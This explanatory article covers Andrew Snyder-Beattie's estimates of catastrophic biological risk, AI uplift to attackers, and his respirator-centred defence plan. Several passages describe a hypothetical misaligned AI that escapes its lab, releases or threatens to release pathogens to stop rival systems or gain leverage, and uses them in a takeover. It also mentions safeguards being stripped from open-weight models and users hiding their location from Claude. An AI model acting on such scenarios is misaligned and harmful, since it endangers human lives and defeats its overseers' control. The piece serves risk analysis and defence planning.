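# Andrew Snyder-Beattie on AI, biological risk and which defences to build first

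## His role and his early arguments, before ChatGPT

Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The programme has given out hundreds of millions of dollars for work on preventing pandemics and surviving the worst of them. His fullest public statements are an essay of October 2025, *The Four Pillars*, and a long interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that produces a podcast. His record from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 consists only of a talk, two academic papers and a few posts.

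He studied economics and then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford centre for research on threats to human survival. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' author page *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* lists him as the institute's director of research. In the 2025 interview he recalled that everyone at the institute was focused on AI. Biosecurity already had a large professional community, but very few of its members thought about the worst outcomes, which drew him to the field. By early 2022 he was a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Let's get serious about preventing the next pandemic*.

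### What makes a biological risk catastrophic

Catastrophic biological risk is the risk of a biological event that kills a large share of humanity or threatens its survival. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Scholarships* page refers to "sudden, extraordinary, and widespread disaster". In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) set rough thresholds of 100 million deaths for a global catastrophe and the death of everyone for an existential one. The 1918 influenza, which killed more than 50 million people, meets neither threshold.

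In May 2014, Snyder-Beattie and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg took questions from the public on Reddit. Sandberg published the highlights in *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain* (2014). Snyder-Beattie said that evolution tends to hold back the diseases public health mostly deals with, because a pathogen that kills its host quickly has little time to spread. Selection therefore trades lethality off against infectivity. But a disease could still be both highly lethal and highly infectious, he added, since "there's no law of physics that prevents such a disease", and for that reason he was particularly concerned about engineered pathogens. A designer can also plan around the medicines and tests that work on known diseases.

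He later helped to set an upper limit on the natural risk in this comparison. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. They concluded that the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10%.

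He added mirror bacteria to his public arguments later, and neither the 2017 paper nor his 2022 list of projects mentions them. They are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which most immune systems might fail to recognise. Many molecules can be left-handed or right-handed, like gloves, and all known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. He told 80,000 Hours that an organism with everything reversed might infect people, animals and even plants, and might persist in the environment without needing to pass from person to person. In October 2025, the philosopher David Thorstad wrote in a thread under *Ajeya's Quick takes* that there was little evidence for existential risk from biology, and Snyder-Beattie offered mirror life as his concrete example. This answers the complaint that nobody will name a scenario, but it is weaker as evidence because nobody can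 observe how such an organism would behave, and he told 80,000 Hours that the uncertainties were large.

### The 2017 talk and paper

There is little written record of Snyder-Beattie's talk "Biotechnology and existential risk". A bibliography entry places it at the 2017 EA Global, part of the conference series of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The entry has a short abstract for an introductory overview and a note that no transcript exists, but no city, day or video link. It doesn't show what he argued or whether he mentioned AI. It is also unclear whether he spoke at other EA Global conferences in these years.

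The paper he wrote that year with Piers Millett, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, is a much better record. He presented it on 6 December 2017 at the institute's session *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk*, at the Palais des Nations in Geneva.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie begin by granting much of the sceptic's case that a disease could not kill everyone. Such a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection and treatment, and no existing disease could do all of this. But each of the worst traits exists separately in some disease. Untreated rabies is almost always fatal, and the 1918 influenza reached virtually every human community. Some populations have also nearly vanished, such as the Western Abenaki of North America, who lost 98% of their people after exposure to European diseases. The paper argues that advances in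 biotechnology might allow someone to combine such traits.

This shows that extinction is possible, but not how likely it is. There were no past cases to count, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three indirect ways of estimating the likelihood.

They took one set of figures from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one.

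Another estimate started from the risk posed by research on dangerous pathogens. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in American laboratories would start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. That gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that 1 such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse.

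The remaining method extrapolates from past violence. Deaths in terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, so the chance that an attack or war kills more than *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to a fixed negative power. Earlier studies had put that power at about −0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism, which makes the chance of more than 5 billion deaths (5 billion)^−0.5, or 0.000014 per attack. If there is one attack a year and one in ten attacks of that size causes extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. For war the power is −0.41, which gives a chance of 0.0001 per war. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would cause a tenth of the extreme cases, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 0.5 in a million.

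| Method | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Power laws for terrorism and war | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

The last column comes from the formula C/(N × L × R). C is the money spent, N the number of events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each event, and R the share of the risk the money removes. For C the paper uses $250 billion, a rough price for a century of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. L is about 10^16 life-years, from a population of 10 billion lasting another 1.6 million years. R is only 1%, because a weapon capable of causing extinction would probably be designed to defeat medicine. With the power-law figure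 for terrorism, N is 0.00014. The expected saving is then 0.00014 × 10^16 × 0.01, or 14 billion life-years, at about $18 each. For a "disaster" killing tens of thousands, the same spending costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year, even though R is 20%.

Nearly all of that advantage comes from L, because it counts people who do not yet exist. Millett and Snyder-Beattie tested this by discounting future benefits at 5% a year. The cost per life-year then rises to between $190,000 and $500,000 on the power-law estimate, above the roughly $100,000 that rich countries typically consider reasonable in health care. It rises to between $330,000 and $16 million on the pathogen-research estimate. They concede that ordinary health spending is then better value, though they still prefer work on extreme risks to work on attacks with few casualties. That preference looks weaker when the comparison is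 with work on disasters, because $16 million is well above even the undiscounted cost per life-year for disasters.

The highest and lowest estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of more than 12,000. Part of the spread comes from mixing different questions, since the survey's lowest figure is for natural pandemics and its highest is for engineered ones. Much of the rest comes from guesses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their 1-in-10,000 step "somewhat arbitrary", and the power law extrapolates from attacks that mostly killed a handful of people to one that kills most of humanity. A later review, *Extinction of the human species*, also describes "deep uncertainty" in the study of the topic.

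A larger gap in the two calculated estimates is that both rest on historical data, so they leave out what the paper calls the primary source of future risk, technology that could "radically democratize" the building of advanced biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie omitted it because any number for it would have been far more contentious. They also note that better vaccines and surveillance could reduce the risk by orders of magnitude. They argue that uncertainty should not reassure anyone, because when an estimate is extremely low, doubt about it usually means the real risk is higher. That is a good reason not to round the risk down to zero, but it doesn't help in choosing between 0.00016% and 2%. Snyder-Beattie's own estimate in 2025, 1% to 3%, is close to the survey's figure for engineered pandemics and far above anything the calculations produced.

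The calculations also do not show that engineered pathogens are a greater danger than nature. The 2019 ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural extinction is about eight times the 2017 figure for bioterrorism. The true natural rate could be much lower than the ceiling, but the case for worrying more about engineered pathogens rests on the argument about evolution and on expert judgement.

In the paper, Millett and Snyder-Beattie called for more research before anyone spent large sums, and for contingency plans for the worst cases. They also wanted a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, whose support unit then had three staff. They favoured diagnostics and medicines that work without advance knowledge of the pathogen.

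### The 2022 list of projects

That preference for defences that work against unknown pathogens runs through the list that Snyder-Beattie and Alley (2022), in *Concrete biosecurity projects (some of which could be big)*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 January 2022. Ethan Alley was then co-chief executive of Alvea, a vaccine start-up. They proposed work in six areas:

- An early detection centre would take samples from volunteer travellers and run metagenomic sequencing on them, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without choosing a pathogen in advance. Even 100 samples a day could help, at a cost below $50 million a year.
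- "Super PPE" means protective suits and masks that are highly effective, easy to wear and cheap. One goal was a suit good enough for the US government to stockpile 100 million of them.
- Medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and antivirals, would need to work against new or deliberately altered threats. Snyder-Beattie and Alley were not ready to recommend large projects here, partly because some of the research could itself help an attacker.
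- The Biological Weapons Convention, by then with four staff and still no means of verification, could gain from prizes for whistleblowers and from a team searching public records for suspicious work.
- Sterilisation technology would kill pathogens by physical or broadly antiseptic means, which are hard to engineer around.
- Refuges would keep a rotating group of people in permanent quarantine. Snyder-Beattie's rough price was $100 million to $300 million per bunker.

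Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought most of these projects could cut catastrophic biological risk by "more than 1% or so", in relative terms. If the risk over the next century were 1%, each of those projects would remove at least 0.01 percentage points of it. They offered no calculation and said they had not investigated the particulars thoroughly. A relative figure avoids the dispute over the size of the underlying risk. Their estimate also implies a far lower cost than the 2017 paper, which had assumed that the same 1% reduction would cost $250 billion. Running the detection centre for a century at $50 million a year would cost $5 billion.

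In the comments, a reader writing as Florin asked why the list included suits and surface sterilisation when only airborne viruses spread fast enough to end civilisation. David Manheim agreed that respiratory disease was by far the most likely cause but pointed to AIDS and to past pandemics that spread by other routes. Another reader asked how safe the world would be with all six projects in place, which can't be determined from the claim of 1% or so for each. Protective equipment, detection, sterilisation and medicines all reappear in the four pillars of 2025, but refuges do not.

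### AI in the early record

In these works AI is a separate danger that competes with biology for attention. In the 2014 session Snyder-Beattie said the world was investing too little in reducing every existential risk, and that the problem was worse with AI because some people did not take the risk seriously at all. The main text of the 2017 paper does not mention AI, even where it discusses technology that might put weapons within reach of more people. The 2022 list mentions AI only at the end, as a competing priority. Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought that from a purely longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the far future, AI might be 10 to 100 times more important than biosecurity, though biosecurity might be easier to solve. They did not list AI among the things that could make a biological attack more likely.

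A call for research four months later came closer to the connection. Binder and Snyder-Beattie (2022), in *Request for Proposals*, offered $500,000 to $2 million for work on the likelihood of a biological catastrophe. They advised against studying how someone might cause one, since the findings could help an attacker. Instead, they asked for historical base rates, such as how often terrorist groups have sought biological weapons or state laboratories have had leaks. To avoid biological detail, they described two imaginary cases. In one, making a catastrophic agent takes ten PhD-level biologists two years and $10 million. In the other, it takes a single biologist two years and $1 million. They asked applicants to help estimate how often someone would create and release the agent in each case.

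AI appears in the call only as another technology whose misuse the same methods might help people think about. But an AI system that could do the work of nine missing colleagues would move the world from the ten-person case towards the one-person case. Binder and Snyder-Beattie did not make this argument.

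## How AI entered his account of the danger

In the interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025 and published that October, the host, Rob Wiblin, argued that AI could stand in for missing experts. He said people worried especially about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, allowing users to remove the safeguards. He suggested that, with advice from such a model, a few dozen people might one day do what had taken the Soviet biological weapons programme thousands of workers. Snyder-Beattie answered: "Exactly. That is quite troubling, yeah."

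Much of what Snyder-Beattie has said on record about AI came about this way, with Wiblin proposing a point and Snyder-Beattie accepting or extending it. His October 2025 essay hardly mentions AI outside its discussion of detection. He went further in a later post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, which lays out his views without trying to win over sceptics.

### How AI could lead to a catastrophe

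Snyder-Beattie mostly added caveats to the idea that AI could give expert help to people who lack skill. He said that an attacker with alarming instructions still has to obtain physical materials, which gives others a chance to intervene. He also agreed with Wiblin that laboratory work is fiddly. He therefore expects limits to uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives someone attempting a harmful task.

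He described the route to mirror bacteria in his own words and in more detail. Some scientists estimate that making one would cost about $500 million. By comparison, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had about $3 million a year for chemical and biological weapons together. Nearly all the scientists in the field now oppose making mirror bacteria, but they have not settled where research should stop. Most mirror-image proteins would be harmless, but making a mirror-image ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, might bring researchers too close to a whole organism. His "nightmare scenario" is that researchers go up to the agreed limit, leaving the components available, and AI systems then guide someone through the remaining steps. He expects the barrier to making mirror bacteria to weaken over decades.

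In his other scenario, the AI is the attacker. He imagined a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, that has escaped from its laboratory but is not yet vastly more intelligent than people. Other companies will soon build stronger systems, so it has little time to act. It might arrange to survive without most of humanity and then release biological weapons to stop those rivals, even if it were unlikely to succeed. He credited part of this idea to Ryan Greenblatt, an earlier guest on the podcast. Wiblin added that an AI cannot catch a disease and could gain a strong bargaining position just by threatening to release one. Snyder-Beattie saw this as another reason to build defences, which would make biological weapons less attractive to such a system.

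By the time of his later post, this kind of scenario had become central to his account. He now thinks most biological risk to human survival is indirect. A pathogen might kill so many people that the survivors could not rebuild industrial civilisation, or an AI might use one as part of a takeover. He has come to doubt that biology would directly kill everyone, even in exotic cases, and finds scenarios involving AI takeover or AI threats harder to rule out. If AI attackers are excluded, his best guess is that about 80% of the risk comes from non-state groups, 15% from states and 5% from accidents by well-meaning scientists. He warns against taking those figures too literally, and thinks AI attackers might eventually pose a greater risk than all the others.

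Fears about uplift were widespread by 2025. In July of that year, the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) warned that AI could make biological attacks easier and increase the harm a skilled attacker could do. Piers Millett, Snyder-Beattie's co-author on the 2017 paper, signed it. Snyder-Beattie is not among the listed signatories, but the list may be partial, since it is headed "Signatories include".

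### Why attackers may gain first

Wiblin put to him the argument that work on biological defences would be wasted if very powerful AI is coming soon. An AI that shared human interests would invent better defences than anything people could plan today, while a misaligned AI trying to kill everyone would release ten diseases in quick succession and defeat whatever defences people had built.

Snyder-Beattie thinks AI may help attackers faster than defenders because it speeds up work with information more than it speeds up manufacturing. A pathogen's design is a small amount of genetic code, but protection requires masks, filters, chemicals and buildings that somebody has to produce in enormous numbers. An AI helping attackers might therefore create many weapons before an AI helping defenders had equipped a population, even if the defenders had the smarter system. Scharfman and Strahle (2026),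 in *Biosecurity Strategy*, also argue that AI scales attack faster than physical defence, but they drew on his four pillars plan, so their agreement is not an independent check.

An attacker has to turn a design into a physical object before it can hurt anyone, as Snyder-Beattie pointed out when discussing instructions from AI. But a contagious pathogen copies itself, so the attacker needs to make very little of it, while the defender has to reach everyone.

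He gave an example of the cost gap that did not depend on AI. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, for well over $1 billion. A researcher later synthesised a related virus for about $100,000. That is a ratio of 10,000 to 1, or 1,000 to 1 if evading checks and acquiring expertise multiplied the attacker's costs by ten. He still thinks defence can work against biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, which he said could get through for most of their history no matter how much the defender spent.

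He answered the pessimistic half of the objection by arguing that AI need not be either harmless or unbeatable. The escaped system in his own scenario is dangerous because it is weak enough to gamble. There could also be many AIs with strange motives, or many people with such motives using them. He mentioned ChaosGPT, an early experiment in which someone gave an AI system the goal of destroying humanity, apparently for fun. It failed, but it shows that someone was willing to give an AI such a goal. His reply shows that defences could matter in some futures with misaligned AI, but not that they would work against a true superintelligence. He named AI attacks that combine several kinds of weapon as a major weakness of his plan.

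### The window of vulnerability

If attackers gain first, there will be a period when someone can make a catastrophic biological weapon but defences against it are not yet in place. Snyder-Beattie calls this the window of vulnerability. Wiblin defined the term in the interview and added that the window might already be open. Snyder-Beattie agreed and said the aim of the four pillars was to close it quickly.

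Another way to shorten the window is for AI to advance faster. According to *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, AI raises biological risk until it is powerful enough to end the danger completely, so biological risk is lowest if AI gets through that period very fast. But the post warns that this means accepting a high risk of AI takeover. Building physical defences early is a way to lower biological risk without accepting that one.

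Universal physical defence once seemed far too expensive to Snyder-Beattie without an industrial boom produced by artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. In his later post he credits Carl Shulman with a "win condition" from 2020 that shaped his thinking, in which humanity could afford, after such a boom, cities with the protection of the highest-security laboratories. His most encouraging change of mind over the 18 months before the post was that existing respirators and air filters might protect a household even against mirror bacteria. He reached that conclusion by "running more numbers", so it still needs practical tests. If it is right, the remaining problem would be supplying enough people.

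He told 80,000 Hours that he wanted a crash programme to put the plan in place in about two and a half years. Wiblin asked whether AI was the reason for that deadline. Snyder-Beattie replied "Possibly," then said he thought the work could be done in that time and saw no reason not to be ambitious. He added that even a 10% chance of AI helping to create biological weapons faster would justify a sprint.

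The reasoning resembles the case for insurance. Suppose, as a made-up example, that if AI does speed up weapons work, there is a 1% chance of an attack that would kill 100 million people. Suppose also that the defences would save half of those people, since Wiblin reported that Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the plan could cut the risks by at least half. With a 10% chance that AI does speed up the work, the expected saving is 10% × 1% × 50% × 100 million, or 50,000 lives. In his October essay, Snyder-Beattie put the cost of the first three pillars at less than $1 billion, or under $20,000 per life.

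A sceptic could accept the 10% and still reject the result, because it depends just as much on the size of the attack and on whether hastily built defences would work. The 10% also does not explain why the programme should take two and a half years instead of one or five, because Snyder-Beattie gave no date by which AI might have this effect.

### How large he thinks the risk is

Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%. He was answering a question about "our lifetimes", and he compared the figure with his chance of dying in a car accident. He did not explain how he reached it. A few minutes later he used the same range for "extinction", a narrower outcome, since a catastrophe can threaten human survival without ending it. In a later post he calls direct extinction unlikely, which makes the distinction more important.

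The range is common in his circle. *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, a sceptical post, notes that many leading effective altruists put the risk of an existential catastrophe from biology by 2100 at between 1.0% and 3.3%, and judges these estimates a bit too high. The agreement adds little evidence, because these people belong to a small community that reads the same papers.

He was more specific about mirror bacteria, which he had previously given a 1% to 2% chance of causing extinction. He thought the danger had fallen by "a factor of two, factor of four, something like that" because scientists had turned against work on them, and he offered 0.25% as the new figure. That is his lowest starting estimate divided by the largest factor, and the full range is 0.25% to 1%. He also thought that if someone released mirror bacteria tomorrow, the chance of catastrophe would be more than 10% but probably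 not more than 80%. If he meant extinction by that, a total risk of 0.25% implies a chance of release between 0.3% and 2.5%.

Snyder-Beattie used the 1% to 3% range for biology to argue that it is at most ten times less important than AI. He supposed, as an illustration, a 30% chance of extinction from AI. The claim just holds if the risk from biology is 3%, but at 1% the AI risk is thirty times larger, and the claim would hold only if the AI risk were 10% or less. These figures give a ratio of 10 to 30, which is still within the range of 10 to 100 that he and Alley suggested in 2022.

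The comparison was only part of his case for working on biosecurity. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies for the worst biological scenarios, and he thought progress was easier to make there than on AI. The good a person can do by joining either field depends on the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that one more person can remove. If the risk from AI is 30 times as large, biosecurity is still the better choice if an extra worker can remove more than 30 times as large a share of the risk there. His argument about neglect makes some advantage plausible, but he did not estimate its size.

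Dividing one risk by the other is also a problem because the two overlap. If an AI kills most of humanity with a pathogen, the deaths count toward both. The overlap could be large, since Snyder-Beattie now thinks that indirect routes, including AI takeover, account for most existential biological risk. Wiblin said during the interview that he had expected an argument about how the two risks were linked.

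### Prevention as Plan A

Although Snyder-Beattie is best known for the four pillars, he described prevention as "Plan A" and said it took most of his programme's budget, without giving the share. The programme funds work to improve DNA synthesis screening and get it into regulation. In this screening, companies that make DNA to order check what customers are ordering and who they are. The programme also looks at safeguards that would stop AI models from revealing how to make biological weapons. He called these common-sense measures that nearly everyone supports, and said the division of the budget might shift if the four pillars could absorb more money.

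Screening and model safeguards obstruct people without a government's resources, so they suit a risk that comes mainly from non-state groups. Safeguards are weakest for open-weight models, which makes physical checkpoints more important. When Wiblin asked whether dangerous help from those models was inevitable, Snyder-Beattie said he thought not, and gave screening as an example of a physical checkpoint.

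Other specialists have reached a similar view. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. Participants thought safeguards on AI models were necessary but insufficient, and several singled out synthesis screening and other supply-chain checks. They also wanted preparations for an attack that gets through. The AIxBio signatories cautioned that AI might help people get around screening. In his October essay, Snyder-Beattie presented the four pillars as a backup in case prevention fails.

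### Evidence on AI uplift in 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence for uplift comes from tests of knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the troubleshooting skill that virologists usually acquire in the laboratory. Introducing a later podcast episode, Wiblin (2026) reported that AI models scored 45%, while leading virologists working in their own areas of expertise scored 22%. Scharfman and Strahle noted that models were still outperforming experts on tests of this kind as of October 2026. Wiblin also described research by the AI company Anthropic in which PhD-level biologists did meaningfully better on weapons-relevant tasks with AI help, and gained more from each new generation of models.

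Novices in a laboratory have gained much less. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* describes a controlled trial that gave some novices an AI model and others only the internet. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded on the main measure, and the AI group's result was not significantly different. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in four. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences were not significant either. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Since so few people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it counts against any claim that AI quickly turns beginners into competent laboratory workers.

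These results fit together if AI helps most where people already have some training. In the hypothetical cases that Binder and Snyder-Beattie described in 2022, the danger grew when one biologist could do the work of ten. The findings on PhD-level biologists, unlike the trial with novices, bear directly on that change. Those findings make it hard to put the chance that AI speeds up weapons work below 10%, the level at which Snyder-Beattie thought a sprint was justified. Nobody has tested his other two routes in this way.

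Specialists disagree about how long the need for hands-on skill will offer protection. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which treat such skill as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined individual can learn difficult practical work, but chemistry is an imperfect guide to growing and handling living things.

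Olvera was more reassured after interviewing biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. They gave nine reasons why biological weapons are rare. She concluded that the weapons are difficult to make and that AI may not change this much in the near term.

Better evidence will be hard to get in time. At the Washington meeting, one participant observed that research influencing policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used AI models from 2022. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviewed what the tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. A model's high score on troubleshooting questions doesn't show how many more people could carry out an attack with its help.

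Reports of actual misuse show only that some people are looking for help. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Hiding a location is suspicious, but users may also do it to get around limits on where a company offers its service. The number of cases does not show whether anyone meant to build a weapon or gained a useful ability.

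Another reason for doubt is that biological weapons serve few purposes. Wiblin raised the usual argument that a contagious weapon would come back to hurt the country that released it. Snyder-Beattie called this a strong argument, but answered that a state might keep such a weapon for retaliation, and that the Soviet Union had invested heavily in smallpox, which is very contagious. He also thought that weapons programmes develop interests of their own and drift away from any sensible strategy. These replies explain why states might develop such weapons more than why they would use them, and he considers deliberate use by a state unlikely.

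Most of the risk in Snyder-Beattie's estimate comes from non-state groups, and he thinks serious attacks by these groups are rare because they lack the ability. If he is right, attacks could become more common as AI improves. Better tools would make much less difference if attacks are rare because few groups want to kill people indiscriminately on a huge scale. Aum Shinrikyo at least shows that an apocalyptic group can have both the interest and the money. Snyder-Beattie said such groups usually lack very talented scientists.

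## The October 2025 plan: respirators and clean buildings first

The four pillars of Snyder-Beattie's backup plan are protective equipment, biohardening (making buildings resistant to pathogens), detection and medical countermeasures. He described it to 80,000 Hours as "basically a plan to buy time". He expects medicines would eventually have to end the worst crises, but they could take months or years to arrive. Until then, masks would protect the people who run power plants, waterworks and hospitals, and clean buildings would give everyone a safe place to take their masks off.

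His October essay covers only the first three pillars, which he thought could give widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. It draws heavily on research by his colleagues Adin Richards and Damon Binder.

### Why he prefers general physical defences

Snyder-Beattie thinks that listing the pathogens that pose the greatest risk and developing medicines against them works well for natural diseases but would fail against a determined attacker. Most such lists would have left out mirror bacteria, for example. Attackers can also modify listed pathogens to evade the medicines, as the Soviet weapons programme did when it engineered a strain of plague to resist more than 15 kinds of antibiotic.

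He starts instead from the fact that every pathogen must physically enter the body to harm a person, and there are only a few ways in, such as breathing, swallowing and broken skin. These routes stay the same however someone designs the pathogen, so blocking them should work even against diseases nobody has thought of.

Breathing is the hardest route of infection to block. People can sterilise water and surfaces, but they can't go without air. By Snyder-Beattie's figures, the lungs also have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes. Rich countries have nearly eliminated water-borne epidemics but still suffer respiratory pandemics. Droplets and dirty fingers can infect people through the eyes, but goggles are much easier to improvise than a good mask.

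Snyder-Beattie thinks the common description of biology as "offence dominant" mixes up two claims. One is that attacking costs less than defending. He accepts this, since the attacker's advantage in his smallpox example was at least 1,000 to 1. His plan doesn't reverse that advantage. If masks for America's critical workers cost $500 million, an attack costing $1 million is still 500 times cheaper. But the same masks work against any airborne pathogen, whereas a vaccine works against one disease or a few close relatives, so each new weapon could require buying another vaccine.

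The other claim is that an attacker will get through however much the defender spends. He rejects this for biology with a thought experiment. If one person sits in a box, and attacker and defender can each release any agent into it, the person probably dies. If ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker infects the first, the defender may lose that person but can build a wall to protect the other nine. He thinks real populations are more like the connected boxes, because people are spread out and it is hard to deliver anything physical to all of them.

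The example assumes the attacker reaches only one box. Several releases at once would leave fewer people to wall off, and bacteria living in soil and dust would threaten every box from outside. Snyder-Beattie also said he was assuming governments could stop the attacks once they began, which he thought would be harder if the attacker were an AI hidden across many servers.

### Respirators

A mask's protection factor is the number by which it divides the particles its wearer breathes in, so a factor of 100 lets through 1%. Snyder-Beattie's essay compares five kinds of equipment, with daily costs based on six months of use:

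| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05 to $0.10 | $0.05 to $0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10 to 100 | $0.50 to $1 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20 to $80 | $0.10 to $0.50 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 |
| Suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000 to $10,000 | $50 to $100 |

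He favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask that seals to the face and has replaceable filters. It protects better than an N95, and because its filters can last six months, it costs about the same or less per day. Powered respirators, which use a fan to draw air through a filter, cost at least ten times as much per day.

Reusable masks also make a small stockpile last longer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, the national stockpile held about 540 million N95s in 2022, for roughly 50 million essential workers. At one mask per worker per day, the N95s would run out in less than 11 days.

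When two people wear masks that filter exhaled as well as inhaled air, the protection multiplies. Suppose a worker without a mask would breathe in 10,000 infectious particles from a sick colleague. If the colleague wears a mask with a protection factor of 100, only 100 particles escape, and if the worker wears one too, only 1 gets in. The combined factor is 100 × 100, or 10,000. Some elastomeric respirators have a valve that releases exhaled air unfiltered, and with those the combined factor stays at about 100.

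Snyder-Beattie checked this against measles, one of the most contagious diseases known. He estimates that under typical workplace conditions, measles infects at most one person every four minutes on average. A factor of 10,000 would lengthen that to 40,000 minutes, or about four weeks of continuous exposure. An infectious person who worked ten eight-hour shifts would then infect 0.12 others on average, and an outbreak shrinks when that number is below one. In the interview he said that "basically nothing gets through" a factor of 10,000, but in his essay he is more cautious and says only that it might be enough.

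This protection depends heavily on keeping the masks on. By the same figures, if colleagues took them off for a half-hour lunch in a shared room, measles could cause about seven infections, roughly 600 times as many as in a full masked shift.

The multiplication also fails when the pathogen comes from soil or dust, because only the person breathing it in wears a mask. A worker outdoors would have only the factor of 100 from their own mask. Snyder-Beattie thought there was a decent chance this would be enough against mirror bacteria, but nobody knows how many would be in the air. Some elastomeric respirators regularly exceed a factor of 300 or even 1,000, and some military gas masks exceed 10,000. He also suggested improvising a powered respirator to fit over the mask.

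#### What the masks would cost

He aims for most of the world's critical workers to have access to an elastomeric respirator within 24 hours. For the United States, he proposed stockpiling 30 million by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, which requires a price below about $17 each. But he also uses a price of $50 in the essay, at which 30 million respirators would cost $1.5 billion, more than his budget for the first three pillars.

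The plan therefore depends on making masks more cheaply. He was "reasonably confident" they could be made for $10, for example by using food-grade silicone instead of medical-grade and one filter instead of two. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for less than $5, though that doesn't show that the masks seal and filter well.

| Price per mask | 30 million masks | One for each of 340 million Americans | Yearly cost for all Americans over 20 years |
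|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $85 million |
| $10 | $300 million | $3.4 billion | $170 million |
| $50 | $1.5 billion | $17 billion | $850 million |

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that masks for every American would be roughly 100 times cheaper than missile defence, on which he said the country spends about $10 billion a year. At $10 each, the masks would cost about a third of that. The gap approaches 100 times only if the cost is spread over a 20-year shelf life, which makes the masks about 59 times cheaper a year at $10 each and 118 times cheaper at $5.

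He said that current testing suggested a 20-year life for the masks but that more tests would be good. In his essay he gives a figure of more than 10 years, and in a footnote he writes that the facepiece can last more or less indefinitely but that the typical recommended storage life is about five years. If the masks had to be replaced every five years, they would cost $680 million a year at $10 each, about a fifteenth of the cost of missile defence. They would still be cheap protection, but his claim would be wrong by a wide margin.

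These figures leave out warehouses, delivery and spare filters. In very dusty workplaces, filters may last only 30 days, which adds about $0.30 to $0.60 per worker per day. Over six months that comes to $54 to $108, several times the price of a $10 mask.

The number of masks needed is uncertain too. Snyder-Beattie cites studies suggesting that protecting 12 to 45 million American workers would prevent infrastructure from collapsing. If there are 50 million essential workers, as the Federation of American Scientists estimates, 20 million of them would not get a mask from his stockpile.

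#### Fit, comfort and delivery

Snyder-Beattie added several corrections to the interview transcript. The most important is about America's N95 stockpile during COVID-19. In the interview, he said that the masks were out of date and their elastic bands broken, and contrasted this with the elastomeric respirator's long shelf life. In his correction, he says the main problem was that there were too few masks. That supports a larger stockpile, but makes the example a weaker argument for longer-lasting masks. He also corrected Wiblin's suggestion that the model he showed, the EM Pro, had won the government's mask competition. It had instead received a federal research grant.

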